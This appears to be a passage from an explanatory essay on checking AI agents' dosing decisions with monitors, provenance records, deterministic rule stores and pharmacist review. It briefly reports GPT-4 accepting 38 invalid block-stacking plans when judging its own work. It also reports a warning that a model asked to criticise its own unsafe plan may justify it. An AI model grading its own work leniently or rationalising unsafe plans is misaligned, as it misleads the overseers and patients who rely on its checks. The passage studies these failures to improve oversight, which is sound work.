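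A formal proof can establish what follows from a rule, but not whether the rule is correct. For example, a program could prove that a rate of 1.0 mg per kg never produces a dose above 150 mg for patients who weigh up to 150 kg. If the correct rate were 0.1 mg per kg, the proof would still be valid, and patients would receive ten times too much. The proof also depends on a correct translation of the written rule into formal logic, which language models often get wrong.

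Past cases provide a more practical test. Zhang compared each database operation with a separate, simpler program on 500 random combinations of data and settings, and found mistakes in both the code and the specification. But past cases give the wrong result when a rule has just changed. The new rate of 1.0 mg per kg would fail every time if tested on the doses approved in May, while the withdrawn rate of 1.5 would pass.

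Each verification method can miss errors that another would catch, so the monitor's operator needs more than a single "verified" flag. A store could record who checked each entry, by what method and against which document. If the clinic later found a reviewer or source unreliable, it could then recheck the affected entries. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) describes a memory system that already records where each fact came from and which earlier fact it replaced.

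### Gaps, errors and upkeep

Every system above leaves something unchecked. RADAR skips a check when it lacks the evidence or can't analyse the query, and Solatorio's program can't verify a number the model didn't tag. The dosing monitor returns "unknown" for a drug with no rule, which makes the gap visible, but an operator who counted only blocked doses would still miss it.

Missing data can make such a monitor unusable. If the clinic's weights lacked units as often as the laboratory records Bradwell and colleagues studied, step 2 would stop 41 of every 100 doses, and staff would soon look for a way around it. Improving the intake form would help more than adding further checks.

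Step 4 would raise fewer false alarms. If correct weights vary around the previous visit's value with *σ* = 0.05, as assumed earlier, about 3 in 1,000 would fall outside the 15% limit. Some of these would belong to patients who really had gained or lost a lot of weight, for whom a second weighing is reasonable anyway.

The rules need continual updating. Suppose, for illustration, that a store has 300 dosing rules and each changes once every two years on average. The pharmacist must enter 150 changes a year, which takes 50 hours at 20 minutes each. If the entries are three days late on average, about 1.2 of the 300 rules are out of date at any moment (300 × 3 / 730).

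When a rule in the store is wrong, the monitor blocks every correct dose of that drug. Staff would probably notice this quickly if the agent had the right table. If the agent and the monitor shared the wrong entry, the agent's doses would pass the monitor's check without raising an alarm.

### When a model writes both the answer and the check

The same danger arises when one language model does the work and also writes or applies the test. Samani and Atkeson discuss a 2023 study in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange a set of blocks. Its first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. After GPT-4 criticised and revised its plans, 55 were valid and 45 weren't. When it judged these revised plans, it rejected one of the valid ones and accepted 38 of the invalid ones. When a conventional program that contained the puzzle's rules checked the plans instead, and GPT-4 revised them in response, 88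 of 100 ended up valid. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may judge their own work better. Dantas and colleagues also warn that a model asked to criticise its own unsafe plan can justify it instead.

Some designers try to limit this by keeping the two jobs apart. In *OpenSkill* (2026), a model first collects facts that are easy to check, such as results a person could calculate by hand, totals that must add up, and published examples with known answers. A new session of a language model then writes tests from these facts, without access to the conversation or code that produced the work. *PRIME* (2026) has the same model reread a source text in a fresh session and accepts its finding only if the two readings agree.

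A fresh session prevents the model from being swayed by its earlier reasoning, but it doesn't help with a misreading the model makes every time, as the self-consistent errors Tan and colleagues describe show. If a model reads "mg per kg per day" as the amount for a single dose, it may make the same mistake in both the answer and the test.

### Models as drafters and people as checkers

An operator could still use language models to draft the store. A model can extract each rule from hundreds of pages of dosing tables and attach the sentence it came from. A pharmacist then checks each rule against its sentence, which should take much less time than finding the rule and encoding it. A deterministic program applies the approved rules, so the model's mistakes can enter only through the draft, where the pharmacist has a chance to catch them.

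How well this works depends on how many errors the reviewer misses, and no published study seems to have measured that when a model drafts the rules and people check them. The evidence on drafts alone is discouraging, since more than a third of the airline rules that a model proposed for NOMOS couldn't work. A program can reject rules like those, but the reviewer has the harder job of noticing a plausible rule with the wrong number.

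A clinic could measure its own review by planting errors, much as Wu breaks a system on purpose to test an alarm. Suppose it adds 20 wrong entries to a batch of drafts, and the pharmacist finds 16 of them (a catch rate of 80%) along with 24 real errors. The batch probably had about 30 real errors, so about 6 remain. With only 20 planted entries, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, which would leave between 2 and 19 errors. The method assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, so the clinic should plant the kind it fears most, such as a correct-looking dose from last year's table.
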